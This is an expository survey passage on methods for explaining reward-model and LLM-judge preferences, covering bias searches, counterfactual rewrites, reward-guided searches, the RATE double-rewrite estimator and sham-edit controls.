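To test whether the search overlooks biases, Wang and colleagues created artificial ones. They used three attributes that a simple program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. Whenever a response had the attribute, they added a fixed amount to its reward and subtracted the same amount from a second copy of the reward that stood in for the judge. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. Then they checked whether the language model proposed the right attribute.

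The search often detected the bias, even when the noise was much larger than the bias. Detection depended much more on how many of the sampled responses had the attribute, and it worked best when a good share had it and a good share did not. Each estimate comes from only ten attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain. The test covered only the first step of the search.

This is mostly because the language model can link an attribute to the scores only if some of the responses it reads have the attribute and others don't. Suppose it reads eight responses to a prompt. If half of all responses have the attribute, the chance of seeing at least one response with it and one without is over 99 percent. If 1 percent or 99 percent have it, the chance is about 8 percent.

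Later rounds can make up for some of this, because the variations do not have to resemble any sampled response. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spacing, appeared in 0.0 percent of the sampled responses. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues tested 320 attributes per topic in three ways. Five rounds with four variations per attribute worked best, followed by three rounds with eight, then a single large round. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that refinement beats a wider initial search.

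A more basic problem is that the search keeps only attributes that the judge rejects, so it discards legitimate reasons for a preference. If a reward model prefers a response because it is correct, the search will never return correctness as an attribute. This is reasonable for finding faults, but an explanation of a particular choice also needs the legitimate reasons. An investigator could select attributes without the judge, or combine the discovered attributes with a fixed list like that of Jiang and colleagues.

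### Lists and searches compared

Neither approach covers everything that affects a preference. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, give some idea of how much may be missing. They converted each response in 27,734 pairs into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes the difference between two embeddings using a few of 32 features. Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had developed this method for human preferences. A language model described each feature, and 18 of the 32 descriptions passed a test on new pairs.

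The features predicted the choices of three LLM judges with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wedgwood and colleagues first trained a network on the judges' choices and took the features from that network, the score rose to between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 features had a description that passed. Much of what predicts a judge's choice therefore has no simple description, at least with these methods. The features only correlate with the choices, so a rewriting experiment would be needed to confirm that they affect the judges.

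A fixed list of attributes is clearly cheaper to use than a search. Jiang and colleagues need 30 rewrites per comparison, and they used the same rewrites for three reward models. Wang and colleagues' search, with the settings they chose, can test up to about 11,000 combinations of attribute and prompt for a single topic. Calls to the judge were their main expense, so they limited the study to one family of reward models.

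Discovered attributes are usually narrower than those on a list. "Triple spaces between words" leaves a rewriter little room for interpretation, so a positive result is easy to understand and check. But a narrow attribute may be only one symptom of a general tendency, as the invented quotations were, and it may not apply to the next pair of responses. A broad attribute such as clarity applies to almost any response but gives a vaguer result. He and colleagues take the most specific approach, training a model to write new attributes for each pair.

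Specific attributes also make it harder to compare models. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for biases in seven LLM judges, starting each search from the same seven known biases. A larger model writes a known bias into the worse of two responses, and if the judge then picks that response, it has to explain its choice. The larger model looks for new biases in these explanations and adds a bias to the collection if it raises the judge's error rate on a separate test set. The searches ended with between 14 and 48 biases per judge. These counts don't reliably show how much more biased one judge is than another, because the biases differ in kind and size. Some may also have passed the test by chance, since it accepts any increase in errors.

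Comparing models requires measuring the same attributes in each. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured a common set of biases in five reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted even in the best of them. Wedgwood and colleagues used a search to find a shared set of features, which they applied to three judges and to human annotators. All three judges tended to favour responses that emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while the humans slightly preferred the opposite.

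Attributes found by searching only one reward model do not allow a fair comparison with another. The search selects attributes because the first model responds badly to them, so that model will probably look worse than one that nobody has searched. A fairer method is to search both models with the same effort, combine the attributes into one list, and test both models on the whole list with new prompts.

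## Generating the perturbed responses

Jiang and colleagues set four requirements for the text a rewriter produces for each attribute. A perturbed response should be well-formed, so that it reads like something a chatbot might write. It should stay close to the original. It should also move the reward against the model's preference, lowering it for the chosen response or raising it for the rejected one. Finally, the rewrites for one comparison should vary, so that together they test many possible reasons for the choice.

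Garbled text may receive an odd reward because the training data contained nothing like it, so that reward is a poor guide to how the model scores ordinary responses. If a rewrite differs too much from the original, a flip in the preference has too many possible causes. Rewrites that all make the same change, like the five objections to dog fighting, test the same reason several times. A rewrite that widens the margin cannot be a counterfactual, because it leaves the preference unchanged.

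Edit distance and semantic distance are two ways to measure how close a perturbed response is to the original, and they can give different results. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, while semantic distance compares the texts' embeddings. Adding "never" to "Use a carpet cleaner" is a one-word edit that reverses the advice, while "Any product made for rugs will do the job" shares almost no words with the original but gives much the same advice. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) takes the first approach and counts a counterfactual as more minimal when it preserves more of the original input. It adds that this does not make a counterfactual the smallest possible change. A program can search for the closest counterfactual to a loan application with a few numerical fields, but nobody can search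 every possible response to a prompt, so a textual counterfactual is only the closest one found.

### Requirements in conflict

Keeping a perturbed response close to the original often conflicts with reversing the preference. In the carpet example, response B has four words and scores 1.5 lower than response A. Adding one word is unlikely to close that gap, and adding instructions makes the response several times longer.

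In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict using simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They asked seven language models to make these predictions, then asked each model to change the details so that its prediction would reverse. They had already collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of details, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

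When the request did not mention the size of the change, the models reversed their income predictions 97 percent of the time on average, but they usually changed far more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to raise its prediction of a house's price above $1.5 million, in 46 percent of cases it proposed the largest house the data allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms, floors and floor area. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36 percent, because most of the changes were now too small. Even with that instruction, the models found the smallest change only 15 percent of the time across all three tasks.

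The rewriter's task is probably harder than the one these models faced, because it has to alter prose instead of numbers and predict a different model's behaviour instead of its own. A single rewrite is unlikely to land just past the point where the preference reverses, so an investigator could request several rewrites of increasing strength for each attribute and score them all. The weakest rewrite that flips the preference is the best counterfactual, and the strongest one that doesn't is the most informative semifactual.

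Closeness to the original also conflicts with variety. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice*, a program that produces altered versions of a sentence, and compared it with three ordinary language models on 300 sentences.

| Generator | Similarity among its rewrites (lower is more varied) | Change in grammatical structure (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, which replaces single words | 0.47 | 1.32 |
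| Polyjuice | 0.34 | 2.13 |
| T5, which fills longer gaps | 0.12 | 3.50 |
| GPT-2, which continues from the opening words | 0.18 | 6.35 |

RoBERTa can only swap words, so its rewrites stay closest to the original but resemble one another. T5 and GPT-2 produce more varied rewrites, but these depart further from the original. The trade-off between closeness and variety is not exact, since T5's rewrites were both closer to the original and more varied than GPT-2's.

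Requiring rewrites to be well-formed can also limit their variety. Polyjuice discards a rewrite if GPT-2 assigns it a much lower probability than the original. Wu and colleagues warn that a stricter filter would also remove changes that are fluent but surprising. This is a drawback when looking for strange preferences in a reward model. For example, a fluency filter might well have removed the triple spaces that Skywork-V2-8B was found to reward.

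### The two-step prompt

Jiang and colleagues prompt a language model twice for each rewrite. The model first lists the words in the response that relate to the attribute, then rewrites the response by changing those words. To make response A less polite, for instance, it might pick out "please" and "you may want to", then change those phrases and leave the cleaning instructions as they are.

Listing the words shows where to edit, which should help keep the rest of the response intact. This works best when particular words express the attribute. It works less well for Response B, which is unhelpful because it lacks instructions, and none of its four words shows where they are missing.

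Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used this method as a baseline and printed their version of the second request. It contains the user's question, both responses and both scores, and it names the attribute as a potential cause of the difference in score. To improve B, the rewriter then has to follow these instructions:

- Make B a better response to the question than A.
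- Make B better in terms of the attribute.
- Change nothing about B except the attribute.
- Centre the changes on the listed words.

The rewriter often can't make B better than A while changing only one attribute. For example, making "Use a carpet cleaner" more polite wouldn't make it a better answer than A's full instructions. A rewriter that tries to make B better anyway will add some instructions as well, and the investigator will then wrongly attribute the flip to politeness instead of helpfulness. The near-identical rewrites in the dog-fighting example are consistent with this, although overlap between the attributes could also have produced them.

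Worsening A involves the same conflict, since the rewriter has to make A a worse response than B. The version that Pathmanathan and Huang printed also mistakenly bans other changes to B instead of A, so nothing in the list, read literally, prevents other changes to A.

Showing the rewriter the scores also risks stronger edits on pairs with a wide gap than on pairs with a narrow one. Flips on pairs with margins of 3 and 0.5 would then come from different amounts of the same attribute, and a preference flip rate would average over both. Showing the rival response lets the rewriter borrow from it. If the improved B recommends diluted dish soap, it may win because it now contains A's advice.

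These features all push towards more flips, though it is unclear how much they matter in practice. That suits someone who only wants examples of reversed preferences, but someone who wants to know which attribute was responsible would do better to leave out the scores, the rival response and the demand to beat it. They would probably get fewer flips, but could interpret them with more confidence.

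### How often the rewrites reverse a preference

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three reward models, all small for their time, with 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. Two of the datasets contain short conversations, one about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness, and the third is HelpSteer2. The main measure was coverage, the share of comparisons in which at least one rewrite of the chosen response and at least one of the rejected response flipped the preference.

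The method's two baselines were Polyjuice and GPT-4o instructed to make random edits. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. Users can choose a type of change, such as negation, insertion or deletion, and mark where it should go. With negation, for example, "It is great for kids" becomes "It is not great for children".

The attribute-based rewrites reached 69 percent coverage for harmlessness, 80 percent for helpfulness and 33 percent for HelpSteer2. Neither baseline exceeded 26 percent on any dataset. Coverage was probably low for HelpSteer2 because its responses are long, so an edit around a few words leaves most of the response unchanged.

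Coverage is a lenient measure because each response gets 15 attempts, one for each attribute. If every rewrite had an independent 10 percent chance of flipping the preference, the chance of at least one flip would be 79 percent for each response and 63 percent for both. Real flips are not independent, because all the rewrites of a response must overcome the same margin. Still, coverage can be high even when most rewrites fail to flip the preference, so high coverage shows only that an investigator will usually have some counterfactuals to examine.

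Attribute-based rewrites beat the baselines because they were much better at improving the rejected responses, though the baselines sometimes did better at worsening the chosen ones. This makes sense, because it is easier to make a good answer worse than to improve a poor one. Negating a sentence or deleting a step often makes a response worse, sometimes by enough to reverse the preference, but a random edit rarely supplies the information that a poor response lacks. Coverage requires reversing the preference both by worsening the chosen response and by improving the rejected one, so a method that seldom improves rejected responses has low coverage however well it worsens chosen ones.

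The comparison does not isolate the value of using attributes, because GPT-4o was told to make the response better or worse in the attribute-based condition but not in the random one. A model would be expected to improve a response more often when asked to do so. A fairer control would ask GPT-4o to make B better than A without naming an attribute. Such rewrites might flip more preferences, since they could correct every weakness at once, but an investigator would not know which correction mattered. The main reason to use attributes is that they make a flip easier to interpret.

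Polyjuice was also at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues designed it for single sentences. A chatbot's response usually has several sentences, and changing one can leave it inconsistent with the rest. Polyjuice made mistakes even on single sentences. In their evaluation on three tasks, crowd workers judged between 76 and 86 percent of its rewrites likely to have been written by a native speaker.

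One advantage of Polyjuice for explanation, however, is that it does not aim for a particular verdict. Wu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels "It is great for kids" as positive, and still does so when Polyjuice changes "kids" to "no one". A method that collected only reversed verdicts would have missed the fault that this semifactual exposes. A rewriter instructed to move the score against the model's preference may similarly miss changes that ought to matter to the model but don't.

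Averaging the distance from the original over only the successful counterfactuals favours a method that succeeds only in easy cases. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, o3 reversed its income prediction only about 40 percent of the time when told to make the smallest change. Its successful changes overshot the smallest possible one by 2 percent of the range of the data, compared with 16 percent when it had no such instruction and always succeeded. This difference overstates the gain in precision, because o3 with the instruction mostly made small changes everywhere, which worked only if the original case was already close to the boundary. To compare two rewriters fairly, an investigator should measure distance on the comparisons that both of them flipped, and report coverage alongside it.

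### Using evidence to guide the edit

He and colleagues keep the idea of locating an attribute before editing it, but they separate the two tasks more strictly. For an attribute such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context", the procedure is as follows:

1. A language model reads both responses and their scores. It decides for each response whether the behaviour is present, absent or unclear, and copies up to five short phrases as evidence.
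2. The procedure drops the attribute unless the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the other.
3. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response or removes it from the higher-scoring one, using the phrases as a guide to where the edit should go.

The second step enforces Lipton's condition that an explanation must cite a difference between the two cases. Harmlessness would fail this step in the carpet example, because neither response recommends mixing dangerous products.

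The rewriter in the third step does not see the scores or the rival response, and it is not asked to make the response win. When it adds a behaviour, it must not correct mistakes, introduce facts or improve the response in general. If no small edit can make the change, it can return "null". This option is useful because some attributes don't fit some responses, and a rewriter that has to return text will probably change more than it should.

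He and colleagues also instruct the rewriter to distinguish removing a behaviour from expressing its opposite. In the carpet example, the less polite version of A opened with an insult. Under their instructions, the rewriter would only delete the polite phrases. Deleting them tests whether A's politeness contributed to its reward, whereas adding an insult tests whether the model penalises rudeness. The deletion is more relevant to why A beat B, since B was never rude.

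To test the procedure, He and colleagues sampled 50 response pairs and had GPT-5-mini rewrite them in three ways. One used the procedure itself, one was a direct rewrite that named the attribute but supplied no evidence, and one was a random edit that did neither. Two language models graded each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it made the intended change and preserved everything else.

| Method | Adding: GPT-5-mini's grade | Adding: GPT-4.1-mini's grade | Removing: GPT-5-mini's grade | Removing: GPT-4.1-mini's grade |
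|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edit | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |
| Direct rewrite | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided rewrite | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |

Random edits could satisfy the first criterion only by luck, so their low grades mean little. The comparison with the direct rewrite is more informative. Evidence improved the grades for removing a behaviour by 1.35 and 0.76 points, but improved those for adding one by only 0.22 and 0.05. This is probably because a rewriter can add a behaviour in one place but must find every occurrence to remove it.

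Some of the improvement may come from the filter in the second step, since dropping unclear attributes leaves easier edits. He et al. attribute the result to filtering and evidence together. GPT-5-mini also graded its own rewrites, although GPT-4.1-mini ranked the direct and evidence-guided methods in the same order.

Even with careful instructions, the rewriter may change more than it was asked to. In one example, a user asked why cattle can fly, and the higher-scoring response began by stating that they cannot. To remove the direct answer, the rewriter moved this statement after the explanation about wings and muscles, and the reward fell from 7.062 to 5.750. But the rewriter also reworded the explanation, which now opens with a general statement about what powered flight requires. Some of the fall may be due to that rewording.

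The lower-scoring response in the same pair described cattle as mammals that eat grass, then claimed in one confused sentence that they have wings but are not naturally capable of flight. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly." at the beginning and left everything else unchanged, including the error about wings. The reward rose from 0.297 to 3.031. Since the new sentence was the only change, it must have caused the rise, though it could have helped by being direct or by making the correct answer clearer.

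### Letting the reward model guide the search

In all the methods described so far, the rewriter can only guess which changes the reward model will respond to. Jiang and colleagues hoped that later work would tie the perturbations more closely to the model under study. Pathmanathan and Huang do this by querying the reward model while generating the text.

Their aim is to find failures, meaning good responses that the reward model scores too low and bad responses that it scores too high. A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To find a good response with a low reward, the search repeats three steps:

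1. A language model trained to give good responses proposes the five most probable next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each of the five tokens added.
3. The search favours tokens that lead to a low reward and that the language model considers probable.

If y is the text so far and t is a candidate token, the quantity to maximise in the third step is

α log π(t | x, y) − r(x, y + t),

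where π is the probability that the language model gives to the token and α controls how much fluency counts. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign on the first term, which would favour improbable tokens. The accompanying code favours probable ones.) To find a bad response with a high reward, Pathmanathan and Huang use a language model trained on reversed preferences and add the reward instead of subtracting it.

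The language model's training is supposed to keep the response good or bad, while the reward model steers the response towards the wrong score. One weakness is that the reward model has to score unfinished responses, although it was trained only on complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this as an approximation, because estimating the final reward for every candidate token would take much more computation.

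This search also involves a trade-off between changing the reward and writing well. When it considered ten or more tokens at each step instead of five, it found more bad responses with high rewards, but the text became less readable. The researchers kept five to avoid meaningless responses.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared the search with attribute-based prompts and random edits on two safety datasets. The search was better at finding good responses with low rewards. The prompts and random edits also found bad responses with high rewards, and the search had no clear advantage there. This fits the finding of Jiang and colleagues that attribute-based prompts are most useful for improving rejected responses. But the comparison on good responses is not entirely fair to the prompts, which are instructions to make a good response worse. Pathmanathan and Huang were looking for responses that stay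 good and still get a low score.

A more serious problem for explanation is that the search writes a new response from the user's prompt instead of editing an existing one. In one example, a user asked how to attack a bank's computers and manipulate market prices. The chosen response in the dataset described some methods and received a reward of 3.28. The search produced a refusal with erratic capital letters and several misspellings, which received −1.21. Pathmanathan and Huang present this as a failure caused by capitalising harmful words. But the reward model might equally have penalised the spelling or the refusal itself, since the two responses have almost nothing in common.

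They acknowledge that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them, and that finding those requires further analysis of attributes. The search is therefore better suited to suggesting attributes than to explaining a preference. An investigator who saw the strange refusal could take an ordinary refusal, capitalise the harmful words, change nothing else and compare the rewards.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that starts with an existing response and paraphrases it for up to 15 rounds, using the reward model's gradients to look for wording that reverses the preference while keeping the meaning. Another test adds a sentence to one of the responses, either warning that the winning response may be harmful or stating that the losing one is helpful and safe. It tries several such sentences and keeps the one that reverses the preference most strongly.

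These edits stay closer to the original in meaning, but the gradient method needs access to the reward model's weights. A paraphrase that flips the preference shows that the preference was fragile, but doesn't identify an attribute that could explain the flip. The search keeps the most effective version, so its success rate reflects the model's response to the worst wording found rather than to typical wording.

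An intermediate approach would keep the named attributes and use the reward model only to select among rewrites. For each attribute, a rewriter could produce ten versions under instructions like those of He and colleagues, and the investigator could keep the closest version that flips the preference. This would adapt the explanation to the model and still attach a name to every change, but it would require ten times as many rewrites. The investigator would also need to check the selected versions, since the preference may have flipped because the rewriter changed something other than the attribute.

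## Separating an attribute's effect from side effects of rewriting

Suppose an investigator asks a rewriter to make a cheerful response gloomy, and the rewriter does so but also corrects three spelling mistakes. If the reward rises, the cause may be the gloomier tone or only the corrected spelling. The corrections are off-target changes, which are changes to something other than the attribute under test. Careful instructions, such as the two-step prompt of Jiang and colleagues, can reduce off-target changes but can't rule them out, and nobody can list all of them in advance.

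Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical correction that needs no such list, called Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE). The rewriter changes the attribute and then changes it back in a second rewrite. The investigator compares the rewards of the two rewrites and leaves out the reward of the original.

### Defining the effect

In RATE, an attribute W is 1 if a response has it and 0 if not. Each response y to a prompt x has two potential outcomes, y(1) with the attribute and y(0) without it, which are otherwise identical. The attribute's effect on the reward for this response is r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)). Only one of the two versions is in the dataset, so nobody can observe the effect directly.

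Reber and colleagues estimate three averages of it:

- The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean over all responses.
- The average effect on the treated (ATT) is the mean over responses that have the attribute. It measures what they would lose without it.
- The average effect on the untreated (ATU) is the mean over responses that lack the attribute. It measures what they would gain from it.

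The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU) can differ a great deal. Making a helpful answer unhelpful might lower its score by 2 points, while making an unhelpful answer helpful might raise its score by only 0.5. For a desirable attribute, the ATT resembles the test in which a rewriter worsens the chosen response, and the ATU resembles the one in which the rewriter improves the rejected response.

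### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

The naive estimate, which requires no rewriting, is the mean reward of the responses with W = 1 minus the mean reward of those with W = 0. This measures a correlation. If the negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will appear to favour positive reviews.

Rewriting avoids this problem by comparing each response with an altered version of itself. Re(y, w) denotes a rewrite of y that gives the attribute the value w. The estimated effect for one response, omitting the prompt for brevity, is as follows.

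| Method | If y has the attribute | If y lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | r(y) − r(Re(y, 0)) | r(Re(y, 1)) − r(y) |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) | r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

Averaging the middle column over the responses that have the attribute estimates the ATT, and averaging the right-hand column over those without it estimates the ATU. The ATE is the mean of the two, weighted by group size.

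One of the paper's examples shows the difference. The attribute is "starts with a vowel", which should not matter to a reward model, and the response is a film review in which Reber and colleagues deliberately misspelled many words.

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | No | −5.6 |
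| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | Yes | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the model appears to penalise an opening vowel heavily. But the double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The rewriter, GPT-4o, corrected the spelling in the first rewrite without being asked, and the second rewrite kept the corrections, so both texts in the double-rewrite comparison are free of typos and differ only in the opening.

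### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite averages are correct under two main assumptions. They divide the properties of a response into the attribute W, properties Z that the rewriter never alters (such as the topic), and properties ξ that it may alter (such as spelling).

1. The values of ξ after a rewrite come from the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. A rewriter that always corrects typos satisfies this.
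2. The reward is a sum, g(W, Z) + h(ξ). A typo must therefore cost the same number of points whether or not the response has the attribute.

Take a response with W = 1 and original properties ξ₀. Let ξ₁ be their values after the first rewrite and ξ₂ their values after the second. The true effect is g(1, Z) − g(0, Z), because h(ξ₀) is the same in both potential outcomes. The two estimates are

single rewrite: g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ₀) − h(ξ₁),

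double rewrite: g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ₂) − h(ξ₁).

In the film review, h(ξ₀) − h(ξ₁) is −2.0, the amount by which the typos change the reward. If the rewriter corrects typos in every response, using more responses will not remove this error. The error in the double rewrite, h(ξ₂) − h(ξ₁), averages to zero because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution. If the rewards are bounded and the responses are a random sample, the remaining random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

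Reber and colleagues present the theorem's conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, and say its purpose is to show that imperfect rewrites can give a valid causal estimate at all.

### How the method performed

Testing the method required attributes whose true effect was known. The vowel experiment added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel and varied the share of misspelled words. The true effect of starting with a vowel should stay near zero regardless of that share. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

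In another experiment, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because the length of a review should have little effect on its sentiment score. They drew a series of samples from the film reviews. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly across the series. A single rewrite removed most of this error, giving an estimate that stayed close to zero but drifted downwards. A second rewrite removed the drift.

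Both experiments suit the method well because a rewriter can change an opening word without affecting the spelling, and it corrects typos whichever direction it rewrites in. The results show that the errors cancel when the assumptions roughly hold, but they are weaker evidence that the errors cancel for attributes such as helpfulness, where the true effect is unknown.

Reber and colleagues then compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that "length bias", the tendency of reward models to favour long responses, may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was designed to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. Its improvement on length looked smaller under RATE than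 under the naive method.

The paper's sample rewrites show how an apparent effect of length can arise. One short answer about video games, which began in lower case and repeated words, had a reward of 0.117. A longer version scored 0.155, and a version that GPT-4o then shortened again scored 0.147. The single-rewrite estimate of length's effect is 0.038, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.007. About four fifths of the apparent benefit disappeared, probably largely because the shortened version kept the tidier prose.

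But the double rewrite can also understate the effect of length. The attribute is only "longer" or "shorter", so GPT-4o may stop shortening before the text is as short as the original. The result is also specific to how GPT-4o lengthens answers. A reward model that ignores padding might still favour answers that are long because they cover more, and whether that is a length bias depends on what "length" means.

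### When the errors do not cancel

The double rewrite cancels out side effects that are present in both rewrites, but not those that the second rewrite undoes. In another of the paper's samples, a response listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. GPT-4o changed this to "is unable to" to make the response negative, then to "prepares you" to make it positive again. The original, negative and positive versions received rewards of 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109, so the double-rewrite estimate for positive sentiment is 0.070. But the negative version was probably also false, and its lower reward may be due to that instead of its gloomy tone.

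If the off-target properties differ between rewrites that add the attribute and rewrites that remove it, the double-rewrite estimate equals the true effect plus the average of h(ξ) over the additions, minus its average over the removals.

A rewriter may also remove information that it cannot restore. One helpful summary of treatments for anxiety scored 0.164, and its unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking", scored 0.047. When GPT-4o tried to make this version helpful again, it no longer had the original information, so it asked the user for more details, and the reward fell to 0.040. The double-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness was therefore slightly negative. It was also negative for two of the other six helpful responses in the paper's random sample for this attribute. For attributes that depend on content, the single rewrite may sometimes give the better estimate.

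The additivity assumption can fail even if the rewriter behaves identically in both directions. Suppose a model gives clean text a reward of 5.0 if it is formal and 4.5 if it is casual, and typos lower the reward by 2.0 for formal text but only 0.5 for casual text. For a response with typos, formality then lowers the reward from 4.0 to 3.0. If the rewriter corrects the typos, the double rewrite compares two clean texts and gives an estimated effect of +0.5, which is correct for clean text but has the wrong sign for the original response.

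Detail and length are harder to separate, because adding detail almost always adds words. Whether the extra length is an off-target change depends on which effect is being measured. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the total effect of an attribute from its direct effect. The total effect includes the influence of mediators, which are variables, such as length, that the attribute changes and that in turn affect the output. The direct effect holds mediators fixed. A rewriter should therefore let the length change when the goal is to measure the total effect, and keep it constant when the goal is to measure the direct effect.

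An investigator can separate an attribute's effect from the side effects of rewriting by using four versions of a response. In the carpet example, response B lost to response A, which scored 2.0, but won once it included instructions. Suppose the investigator adds two more versions with these invented rewards.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | "Use a carpet cleaner." 0.5 | The same advice padded with filler: 1.1 |
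| Instructions | "Spray cleaner, wait, blot." 1.7 | Full instructions: 2.3 |

The instructions add 1.2 at either length, and the length adds 0.6 with or without instructions. The preference flips away from A only when both changes are made. An explanation based on the original rewrite would have attributed the flip to helpfulness alone. The table is also a small test of additivity, because the instructions would add different amounts in the two columns if detail and length interacted.

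A rewriter needs explicit rules for compressing longer responses. *VoirDire* (2026), a work on combining the verdicts of LLM judges, prompted a rewriter to compress restaurant and business reviews by removing only redundancy and filler, keeping every fact, number, name and claim, and adding nothing new.

### Explaining a single comparison

Reber and colleagues say their question differs fundamentally from that of counterfactual explanation. They measure an attribute's average effect across many responses, which can differ from its effect on a single response. If an attribute raises half of the rewards by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, its average effect is zero even though it changes every reward.

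The theorem's proof is still useful for single cases because it starts with one fixed response and averages over the rewrites that the rewriter might have produced. Under the same assumptions, averaging over many double rewrites of response A therefore gives the attribute's effect on A, whereas a single double rewrite leaves in random errors that averaging would cancel.

Suppose off-target changes move the reward of each rewrite randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two rewrites then has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Estimating the effect to within 0.2 points with 95 percent confidence would take about (1.96 × 0.71 / 0.2)² ≈ 48 double rewrites. With 15 attributes, two responses and two texts per double rewrite, one comparison would require 2,880 texts. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews. At that rate, each comparison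 would cost about $3.50, which is affordable for a few important cases but expensive for thousands.

Even one double rewrite can reveal a misleading flip. Suppose the misspelled film review had competed with a response that scored −6.5. The original review would lose with −7.6, and the first rewrite would win with −5.6, which suggests that the review lost because it began with a vowel. But the second rewrite also begins with a vowel and would still win, so the vowel cannot be the reason for the flip.

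An investigator can apply the same check to any counterfactual by having the rewriter change the attribute back and comparing the result with the rival response. If the original preference returns, the preference changed because of something the rewriter altered and then restored, either the attribute or a property that changed with it, such as length. If the original preference does not return, the cause may be an off-target change, or the rewriter may have failed to restore the attribute, as in the anxiety example, and someone has to read the texts to tell which.

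A related check compares the reward of the original response with that of its twice-rewritten version. A large gap, such as the 2.0 points for the film review, shows that rewriting made a lasting change. A small gap does not rule out side effects, since the response about the criminal justice degree returned almost exactly to its original reward even though its meaning had changed badly during rewriting.

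This assumes that the attribute makes sense for the response. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative. The result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Averaging would not make these rewrites informative about sentiment.

### Sham edits

Another safeguard is to make placebo edits, which leave the attribute unchanged, and measure how much they change the reward. If they change it as much as the intended rewrite does, the investigator has no evidence that the attribute matters.

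In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much comparing an attribute's effect with that of paraphrasing can alter a conclusion. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. They then reanalysed a published study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, and found a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 tests.

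The sham edits must be about as large as the real ones, since larger edits usually have larger effects. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens each real edit changed and asked a language model for a paraphrase that changed a similar share. If the model had not matched that share after 50 attempts, they used the closest paraphrase that changed fewer tokens, so that the comparison would not be too strict.

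Gender could still have an effect even if the flip rates are similar, because gender swaps could push answers consistently in one direction while paraphrases push them in both. Using a test for direction, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias in a different task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies.

For a single response A, an investigator could make 20 sham edits and rank their rewards together with that of the real rewrite. If the real rewrite affects the reward no differently from a sham edit, it has a 1 in 21 chance of receiving the lowest reward. An investigator who tests 15 irrelevant attributes this way should still expect about 0.7 false alarms, so the size of the difference in reward matters as well as the rank.

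When the real edit adds text, the sham edit should add text too. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses this design for a model that chooses between profiles. When the model's stated reason for rejecting a profile is a missing attribute, the experimenter inserts a sentence that supplies the attribute and has the model choose again. A separate condition inserts an unrelated sentence instead. If both sentences change the choice equally often, the stated reason has no special influence.

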